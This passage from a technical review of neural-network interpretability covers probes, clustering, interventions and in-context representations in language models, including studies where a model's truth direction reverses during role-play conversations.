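Discriminant analysis by colour showed that the hidden patterns for all scenes containing something red occupied one region, and those for all scenes containing something blue occupied another. Patterns for scenes with one red and one blue object lay where the two regions overlapped. Grouping the same patterns by shape showed another set of overlapping regions. A single pattern could therefore belong to the regions for red, blue, circle and triangle at once.

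This is an efficient way to organise a layer. If every scene also had one of two background colours, the number of scenes would double, and so would the number of separate clusters to find, but there would be only two more regions. *On the Systematicity of Internal Representations in Connectionist Networks* similarly proposes that groups of decision boundaries mark out the regions that stand for abstractions.

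Wiles and Ollila were surprised to find that the patterns also fell into separate regions for scenes with no objects, one object and two objects, since no output unit had to report the number of objects. They suspected that the 20-unit layer had enough spare room to keep distinctions the task didn't need, so they trained a network with only eight hidden units. In that network, the regions for different numbers of objects were no longer separate.

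Even so, the number of objects must still be recoverable from the smaller network if it reproduces its scenes correctly, because anyone could count the objects in the output. The smaller hidden layer lost the arrangement that made the number easy to read from it. Bullinaria's random groups are also a reason to be careful with discriminant analysis, although the risk is smaller with 100 patterns and 20 hidden units than with 160 patterns and 300 units.

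### What drives a unit and what it affects

The same distinction applies to single hidden units. An analyst can group units that respond to similar inputs, or units that have similar effects on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found little agreement between the two groupings, although they had expected them to broadly match in a well-trained network.

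They trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units. For every pair of units in a layer, they calculated four kinds of similarity, each in two versions. The two "upstream" kinds measured whether the units' activities varied together across images, and whether the units were sensitive to the same changes in the pixels. The two "downstream" kinds measured whether changes to the units had similar effects on the outputs, and how the effect of one unit on the network's error depended on the other.

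The measure of effects on the outputs is

Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) · | Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ) |

where K is the number of images, and ∂yₒ/∂hᵢ is the rate at which output o changes when unit i changes, for image k. In the last hidden layer this rate is simply the weight from unit i to output o, because the outputs are weighted sums. If one unit has weights of 3 and 0 to two outputs and another has weights of 0 and 3, their downstream similarity is zero. They could still come on for exactly the same images, which would make them very similar upstream.

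The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks and found a slightly larger gap between the families. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was present before training, so agreement alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The upstream measures came to agree with one another only through training.

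This result is about groups of units, not groups of patterns, and it comes from small networks and an easy task. But it is a problem for the common practice of naming a unit after the inputs that activate it and assuming the name also explains what the unit does.

### Changing a pattern and watching the output

Measuring weights and derivatives is one way to estimate what a pattern affects. Another is to change the pattern and run the rest of the network. The analyst picks a direction d of length 1, adds some amount α of it to the hidden pattern h, and sees whether the output changes. For an output unit with weights w, the total changes by

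α(w · d) = α‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction and the weights. Moving a pattern at right angles to the weights has no effect on that unit, however far it moves.

Reading a pattern through the weights that use it can expose information that a probe can recover but the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer with two hidden units produces (1, 1) for plural nouns and (0, 0) for singular ones. The output unit for plural verbs has weights of 8 and 0 and a bias of −4, so it uses only the first hidden unit. A probe with weights of 0 and 8 and the same bias distinguishes plural from singular equally well using only the second hidden unit, which the output unit ignores.

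| Hidden pattern | Probe's estimate for "plural" | Output for a plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The probe is always right on real inputs, which produce only the first two patterns. The last two patterns come from changing one unit by hand. They show that the probe reads the second unit, while the output depends only on the first.

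Bullinaria did not run this test on his discriminant directions, but the result can be calculated from the angles he gives. In the network with 300 hidden units, the direction from discriminant analysis was at 113° to the one defined by the output weights for the two *i* sounds. After he adjusted it to classify all his items correctly, the angle was 63°. Both are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Moving a pattern along the adjusted direction would therefore affect the choice between the two sounds only 45% as much as an equal move along the output-weight direction (cos 63° = 0.45). With 30 hidden units, the angles were 24° and 3°, so the effects would be 91% and almost 100%. A direction that separates the words perfectly can thus be a poor guide to what the network uses, especially in a layer with many more hidden units than the task needs.

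In the Jacobian lens experiment of 2026, Anthropic's researchers swapped parts of a language model's patterns. The part that the lens could not read held most of the variance, so a probe could presumably have used it to tell concepts apart. Yet swapping that part rarely changed the model's answer as intended. For this task, at least, the answer did not depend on most of the recoverable difference between concepts.

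The opposite mistake is also possible, because a change can have no effect even when the network uses the information. If the output unit in the table had weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −5, its total for a plural noun would be 15. Setting either hidden unit to zero would leave a total of 5 and an output of 0.99, so someone who tested the units one at a time could conclude that neither mattered. Setting both to zero would lower the output to 0.01. This kind of redundancy is common. Lange and colleagues found signs of it in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Groups of units in these networks came to behave almost like copies of one another.

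Changing a pattern can also create one that no input produces, such as (0, 1) or (1, 0) in the plural example. The effect on a single weighted sum is easy to predict, but a stack of later layers might respond in a way it never would to a real pattern. A safer test replaces part of one input's pattern with the same part of another's. Each part is then realistic, although the combination may still be new.

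### The choice of readout

All of these methods depend on which later units the analyst looks at. Even in the small bird system, two sets of weights receive Tweety's pattern. The object encoder's output units use it to recover *tweety* and Penguin, and the assertion encoder uses it to form an assertion about flying. An analyst who read the pattern through the first set would say it represents Tweety as a penguin, while one who followed the second set into the inference network would say it represents a thing that can't fly. Neither reading is wrong, and nothing in the weights makes one of them the real content.

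One response is to ask what any possible readout could extract, but the answer depends on what kind of readout is allowed. Wiles (1993), in *Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks*, describes networks that have to send eight values through two hidden units. The patterns spread out around an octagon, and each output unit's boundary cuts off one corner. A single later unit could also pick out any run of neighbouring corners, but no straight line can separate the first and third corners from the rest, because the second is between them. If the values were colours, a single later unit might be able to detect red, or green, but not the group "red or green", which would be easy to detect with one more hidden layer.

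Wiles also trained a network on three variables with 14 values each, and it learned to represent each variable with a separate pair of hidden units. A later unit could then detect any combination of values from different variables, such as a red triangle. The restriction applies to groups of values within one variable, such as "red or green". Whether such a group counts as something the layer represents therefore depends on whether the analyst allows only a single weighted sum or something more powerful. The hidden patterns are the same in both cases.

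In a deep network, which weights matter can also change from one input to the next. Suppose a later unit's activity is the larger of zero and 5h + 5c − 8, where h and c are the activities of two hidden units. When c is 0, raising h from 0.7 to 1 leaves the later unit at 0, because the sum stays negative. When c is 1, the same change raises the later unit's activity from 0.5 to 2. The weight on h is 5 in both cases, but its effect depends on what else is active. An average over many inputs, like the one Lange and colleagues use, can therefore give h a moderate importance that it doesn't have for any particular input.

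## How context changes hidden patterns in language models

In a transformer, much of a word's hidden pattern comes from the other words in the text. Attention is the only operation that lets one word's hidden pattern affect another's.

### How attention mixes in other words

The word *bank* enters a transformer with the same pattern in every sentence, apart from any information about its position. Each layer then adds something to that pattern. To work out what to add, the attention step turns the pattern for *bank* into a list of numbers called a query. It also turns the pattern of every word that *bank* can draw on, including *bank* itself, into two more lists, a key and a value. A word's score is the inner product of the query and that word's key, divided by the square root of the key's length (how many numbers it has). If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, word j gets the share

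aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The shares are all positive and add up to 1. The layer multiplies each word's value by its share and adds the results to the old pattern:

new h = h + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Suppose *bank* starts at (1, 1) in the phrase "the river bank", with these scores and values.

| Word | Score | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.09 | 0, 0 |
| river | 2 | 0.67 | 0, 2 |
| bank | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5, 0.5 |

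The new pattern for *bank* is (1.12, 2.45). If *savings* in "the savings bank" has the same score as *river* but a value of (2, 0), the new pattern for *bank* there is (2.45, 1.12). The two occurrences of *bank* start with the same pattern and end with patterns 1.88 apart.

A real model has many layers. Each layer runs several sets of queries, keys and values side by side, then passes each word's pattern separately through a small network. The weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed after training, but the shares depend on the text, so the surrounding input can change a word's pattern without changing any weight.

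BERT's attention draws on words to the left and right. Models that generate text usually draw only on earlier words, so in "the bank of the river" their pattern for *bank* can't contain anything about *river*. These models have to resolve the ambiguity of *bank* at *river* or later, where the patterns can draw on both words.

Two successive attention layers can do more than a single layer can. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a well-known arrangement called an induction head. The first layer adds the previous item to each position's pattern. The second uses the current item to find its earlier occurrences and retrieves whatever followed them. Given "apple car bird apple", such a circuit can add *car* to the pattern for the second *apple*, even though only this text connects the two words.

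### Separating uses of the same word

If attention works as it does in the *bank* example, different uses of a word should produce patterns in different places, and we should be able to tell them apart by the distances between patterns. The early evidence comes from BERT. In a simple case, Dalvi and colleagues found neighbouring clusters for percentages and sums of money. A number like 9.6 could belong to either cluster, depending on whether a percent sign or "billion euros" came after it. Averaging the patterns for 9.6 would have blended the two uses.

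However, the surrounding input doesn't always determine how a model represents a word. Dalvi and colleagues also found the name *Musa*, from a list of bookings that appears to come from a football report, in a cluster of names associated with the Arab region. The sentence didn't mention a region; BERT had learned that association during training.

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, isolated the effect of the surrounding input more cleanly, because they used the special marker that BERT places at the start of every sentence. The marker is always the same, so any difference between its patterns must come from the rest of the sentence. They described each pair of sentences by the grammatical features on which the two differed, and looked for the weights that best predicted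 the distance between the patterns. In the simplest version,

(distance between sentences i and j)² ≈ the sum of w_f over every feature f on which they differ

Suppose the weight is 9 for whether a sentence is a statement or a question, and 1 for its tense. The distance from "He smiles" is then about 1 to "He smiled" and about 3 to "Who smiles?". A cluster tree would therefore separate statements from questions first, then divide each group by tense.

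Jalouzot and colleagues found nested groups of this sort. In layer 7, one set of sentences split first by whether a noun was singular or plural, then by where a relative clause was attached, and then by the verb. The relative-clause split appeared only from layer 5 onwards. In an untrained BERT, a kind of control that Elman's cluster tree lacked, the importance of each feature stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.

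These results favour distance-based readings when context means the surrounding input. They show that the patterns changed, but not how the changes affected later layers. Jalouzot and colleagues expect nearby patterns to have similar effects on later computation, an assumption that failed for *pint* and *tint* in Bullinaria's network.

### Familiar words with new relations

A prompt, the text that a user gives a language model, can also define relations that contradict what the model learned about a word. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden patterns rearrange to fit these relations. The title stands for "in-context learning of representations". In-context learning happens within the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed.

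Park and colleagues placed common words with no obvious connection, such as *apple*, *sand* and *math*, at random on a square grid. A random walk then moved from word to word along the grid's links. The prompt listed the words in the order visited and never mentioned a grid. Other prompts listed random pairs of neighbours from a ring, or the words visited on a walk over a honeycomb. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and four other models from the Llama and Gemma families gave similar results.

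For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden patterns from its occurrences among the last 50 words of the prompt. They then plotted these on the first two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. The plot had no clear structure with a short prompt, but with a long one the words formed a recognisable grid. In one test that arranged the words in a ring, *apple* and *orange* were close together in layer 6, perhaps because both are fruits. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were in the ring.

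Park and colleagues measured how well the patterns fit the links between words using the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the patterns of linked words. Dividing this by the same sum for all pairs of words normalises it. For example, if a ring links *apple* to *sand*, *sand* to *orange*, *orange* to *math*, and *math* back to *apple*, the energy is the sum of the squared distances for those four pairs.

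| | apple | sand | orange | math | Linked pairs | All pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by old meaning | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 66 | 68 | 0.97 |
| Arranged as the ring | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

The energy fell as the prompt grew. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a permitted next word, so the patterns had taken on the new structure before the model's predictions reflected it.

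The prompt supplied surrounding input, but it also expressed relations among items, as a training set normally does. The first two senses of context are therefore less distinct here than they were for Elman's network. If an analyst had labelled a region of activation space "fruit", the label would stop being accurate partway through a single text.

Old relations between words can survive a new context, though. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week into a new ring, the first two principal components still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet once the prompt was long enough, the model's predictions followed the new ring. Ordinary distances depend most on the first components, so a list of nearest neighbours would probably have put Monday next to Tuesday even while the model was using the new order to make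 predictions.

### Does the geometry show a map?

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the structure of the graph. But Tony Plate's objection to Elman's averages applies here too. In a random walk, each word comes right after one of its neighbours on the graph. Even if attention only added a little of the previous word to each pattern, the average patterns for neighbouring words would still be closer together.

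Suppose a walk goes around a ring of six or more words. Each word's own pattern has length 1 and is orthogonal to all the others, and the model adds half of the previous word's own pattern to it. A word's averaged pattern is then its own pattern plus a quarter of each neighbour's. In these averaged patterns, neighbours are 1.12 apart, words two steps apart are 1.46 apart, and more distant words are 1.50 apart. The energy would be low even though the model had inferred nothing about the ring.

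This simple mixing can't be the whole explanation. Apart from random variation, its effect would stop growing once the 50-word window was full. But when other researchers repeated the experiment with the same window, the fit generally kept improving with longer prompts. An induction head might explain the improvement if it retrieves neighbours more reliably after more repetitions.

Park and colleagues did compare the model with a version of copying. If a model could give a correct answer for any word it had already seen, its expected accuracy after l random words from a set of n would be

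1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 50 words, the copying formula predicts 64% accuracy after 50 steps and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy on the ring and the square grid instead rose slowly at first and then suddenly faster. This difference rules out perfect copying from the first sighting, but Llama could still have a copying circuit that gradually becomes reliable. On the honeycomb, Llama generally did worse than the formula.

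In a more informative test, Park and colleagues took the pattern for the last word in the prompt and changed its first two components to those of another word on the graph. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases for the ring and 57% for the grid, compared with 20% and 17% when they changed nothing. When they changed three components, the figures rose to 77% and 68%. So the model was using the part of the pattern that contained the new arrangement, though Park and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete.

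Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two competing graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the patterns represented both graphs at once, in orthogonal directions. They argue that copying local transitions alone can't easily explain this. But adding neighbours from both graphs might also leave traces of both, so their interventions are stronger evidence. Replacing late-layer patterns with ones from a different prompt transferred almost all of that prompt's preference for a graph. Adding the difference between the two graphs' patterns shifted predictions the intended way, while control changes of the same size did not. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers structure and copies transitions in parallel, which seems the most reasonable view for now.

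Clustering ignores the order in which patterns occur, as Elman complained. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that order in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treating successive patterns as points on a path and calculating the angle between one step and the next. Points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give an angle of 0°, and moving the last to (1, 1) gives 90°. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, ordinary text produced straighter paths than the same text with its words shuffled.

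The path of hidden patterns for a walk on a grid of 36 words also became straighter as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 words. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that straighter paths make the next pattern easier to predict. Across five prompt lengths, straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to permitted next words, but two measures that both rise across only five points will often correlate highly.

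To check whether the model was copying from the prompt, they tested it on short walks that were absent from the prompt and on others that had appeared there once. The paths were equally straight, and the scores hardly differed. This is evidence against the model copying whole sequences. But a grid of 36 words has only 120 possible one-step moves, and a walk of 1,024 words contains each one eight or nine times on average, so the model could still have copied single moves.

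In prompts made of separate questions and answers, paths became straighter only in repetitive parts, such as the template around each question. Straightness wasn't related to how well the model did. The geometry therefore depends on the kind of task in the prompt.

### New patterns that the model barely uses

The intervention results concern the task that the prompt set up, predicting the next word of the walk. A second task can show whether the model can use the new arrangement for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the rearrangement in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. They then asked for the next word in two ways. In one, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so the model had to begin a reply before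 giving the next word.

The patterns fitted the graph about equally well in both cases, perhaps slightly better in the second, but the models reliably chose a permitted word only in the first. Even a short interruption was enough to make their choices unreliable without weakening the patterns' fit to the graph.

The second experiment was harder. After a walk, the prompt gave word pairs as examples of a rule, such as "move two steps", and then a new word to apply the rule to. On a grid of 16 words, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time. Always choosing a word that had appeared next to the given one, without working out the rule, would score about 33% on the one-step version. When Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was only part of the difficulty.

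Lepori and colleagues describe the learned patterns as largely inert, meaning that an analyst can recover the structure but the model doesn't use it. The surrounding input changed the patterns without a matching change in downstream use. But they also found that when the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their patterns fitted the grid less well than they had during the walk. Some of the failure may therefore be because the new arrangement had weakened by the point where the model had to use it.

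In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got models to use their in-context representations by putting up to 32 complete demonstrations before the same problem. Each demonstration contained its own walk, examples of the rule and an answer, and each assigned the words to the grid differently, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to the next. Accuracy improved for all three sizes of Qwen3 and on all five kinds of grid.

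Demonstrations did not seem to help the model build a better map, which would have been the obvious explanation. Matsutani and colleagues tested this with a probe that reduced each pattern to a few coordinates and predicted from the distance between two words whether they were linked. The probe's score hardly changed as they added demonstrations, and neither did the Dirichlet energy or the relative positions of the words.

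The map's location in activation space did change. Probes trained with demonstrations failed on patterns from prompts without them, because the relevant directions had moved. All the patterns also shifted together, in a direction nearly orthogonal to the map. When Matsutani and colleagues removed the map from the patterns, accuracy fell more with demonstrations than without, relative to removing random directions. They note that this comparison doesn't control for removing other information relevant to the task.

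Moving a map could matter because a hidden unit's effect can depend on which other units are active. A later unit may respond to the map only when another unit is active. If the move turns on that other unit, the model can start to use the map. The distances between the words won't change as long as the unit that was turned on has the same value for every word in the prompt.

The most serious problem for a distance-based reading is that distances within a prompt gave the same result whether or not the model could use the map. On Churchland's theory, if we set aside the patterns' causal relations to the environment, the words would have had nearly the same content throughout. The weights were also the same throughout, but the surrounding input moved the patterns to a place where those weights had a different effect. An analyst therefore needs to know both the location of the patterns and the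 weights that receive them.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Directions can be just as sensitive to the surrounding input. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that seemed to distinguish true answers from false ones. They gave Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, basic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The true answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. They supplied both answers to each question in turn, recorded the hidden pattern at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones.

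They summarised the result as a margin, which adds up the following difference over a set of questions:

probe's score for the true answer − probe's score for the false answer

If the probe gives a score of 3 to the true answer and −2 to the false one, the difference is 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the difference is −3, and the direction has reversed for that question.

Lampinen and colleagues caused a reversal with a few lines of text. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two questions with wrong answers. False answers to other questions then scored higher than true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The most likely explanation in these cases is that the analyst mislabelled what the probe measured. The probe may have found a direction for "the answer expected here", which happens to match the truth in ordinary conversations.

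They therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with the true answer labelled as true in both. Then they placed prewritten conversations before the questions. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for questions on each conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

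The model's own answers changed as well. These are the percentages it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 12 | 95 | 95 |
| The model's identity | 90 | 27 | 87 | 63 |
| Consciousness | 86 | 46 | 36 | – |
| Chakras | 78 | – | – | 0 |

The consciousness row needs some care, because people disagree about what the right answers are. The chakras row is more straightforward.

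The reversal also occurred when Gemma had produced the replies itself. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model becoming conscious and the other about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the patterns reflect the role the model is playing at that point rather than a change in what it knows. The swings in the scripted argument support this interpretation, since the model's knowledge is unlikely to reverse with every speaker.

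The probe's label failed again because which answers it classified as "true" depended on the role. The patterns had also changed, since the same answer to the same question fell on the other side of a fixed boundary. It is less clear whether the model used this direction. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the patterns after the answer was in the text, so those patterns could not have caused that answer.

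To get evidence about whether the model uses such directions, they fitted another one at the position just before the answer and pushed patterns along it. This made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. The weights were the same in both cases, so the conversation had changed the effect of moving along that direction. An analyst who had tested the direction only in a short prompt would have predicted the wrong effect after the chakras conversation.

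The smallest version of Gemma 3 tested, with 4 billion weights, showed little reversal. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, and they haven't identified the mechanism.

### What sparse autoencoders assume about successive words

A sparse autoencoder gives a direction the same label wherever it appears, which is risky if context can reverse what the direction indicates. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point to another assumption behind sparse autoencoders, about how directions behave from one word to the next.

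Training adds up a penalty at every word, based on the amounts of the directions used there. In statistics, minimising a penalty is equivalent to assuming that amounts with a lower penalty are more probable, with probability proportional to e^(−penalty). If the penalties at two successive words are r₁ and r₂, then

e^(−(r₁ + r₂)) = e^(−r₁) × e^(−r₂)

Multiplying two probabilities in this way is correct only when the events are independent. The autoencoder's penalty therefore treats the directions present at one word as unrelated to those present at the next. Suppose one word in a hundred comes from a legal text. If words were independent, two such words in a row would occur once in ten thousand pairs. They actually occur almost once in a hundred, because legal texts run for many words.

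This doesn't stop an autoencoder from finding "legal text" at every word of a contract, since the patterns contain that information. But the penalty doesn't encourage consistency, and using it assumes that about the same number of directions is enough everywhere. Lubana and colleagues found that the patterns in two language models became more complex later in a text. Combining the patterns of the previous 500 words could also account for up to 80% of a pattern's variance. Part of that comes from having so many patterns to combine, since 500 random directions in a space with 2,000 axes would account for a quarter of the variance on average.

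Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each pattern into two parts:

pattern = predictable part + novel part

An attention step builds the predictable part of each pattern from earlier words. A sparse autoencoder handles the rest, the novel part, so the independence assumption applies only to that part. Trained on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, the method reconstructed patterns about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The predictable part made up around three-quarters or more of the reconstruction's size, but by itself it explained only 11–17% of the variance, compared with about 65% for the novel part. The predictable part mainly captures the large, slowly changing component, and the novel part captures the differences between one word and the next.

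The separation reveals structure that ordinary autoencoders hide. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, two words had more similar predictable parts when they came from the same event than when they came from different events. In chat transcripts, the predictable parts separated the user's words from the assistant's. The codes from ordinary autoencoders grouped words mostly by form, so occurrences of *and* tended to cluster together wherever they came in the story.

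Some of this smoothness comes from the method. Two words close together in a text are preceded by almost the same words, so their predictable parts will tend to be similar whatever the story is about. Words from the same event are also closer together than words from different events. To show that event boundaries matter, one would need to compare same-event and different-event pairs separated by the same number of words.

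In a recent test of whether patterns can separate two uses of a word, Lubana and colleagues also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which *man* is a verb. Clusters of the predictable parts linked *man* with *the boat*, as the correct reading requires, while ordinary autoencoder codes tended to link the words in the misleading phrase "the old man". Gemma processes each word using only that word and those before it, so the pattern for *man* can't reflect the later words that show it is a verb. The link must come from the patterns for *the boat*.

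For Park's grids, the predictable part showed the new arrangement clearly, while ordinary autoencoder codes showed it only partly. But when Lubana and colleagues replaced one word's predictable code with another's, the model's predictions changed as the graph required for only four of nine words. In most of these experiments, then, the analyst's tool missed the effect of the surrounding input. The experiments provide much less evidence about which parts of the pattern the model uses.

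### Directions that keep their role

Much structure survives a change of context. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, for example, a probe fitted on short prompts still separated true from false answers to basic science questions after long and strange conversations. This is reassuring for an analyst whose new questions resemble the old ones, but the probe failed on questions about the topic of the conversation, which are the ones that most need checking.

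A stricter test of stability is whether the same intervention has the same effect in different contexts. Pushing patterns along the direction for "yes" had broadly similar effects on questions about consciousness with and without the long conversation, but opposite effects on questions about chakras. So a direction can be stable for some subjects and not for others. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

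The Jacobian lens gives some evidence that directions keep the same role across a wider range of prompts. It averages effects over many prompts, so it would find little if every direction's role changed with every text. Yet swapping the parts it identified often changed Claude's answer as intended. Because averaging may favour directions with stable roles, this result doesn't show how common such directions are.

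Stability also depends on what the analyst measures. In Park's experiment, the hidden patterns kept the days of the week in their ordinary order while the model's predictions followed a new one. Lampinen and colleagues found the reverse when they extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for basic science questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The margin for questions about chakras partly recovered.
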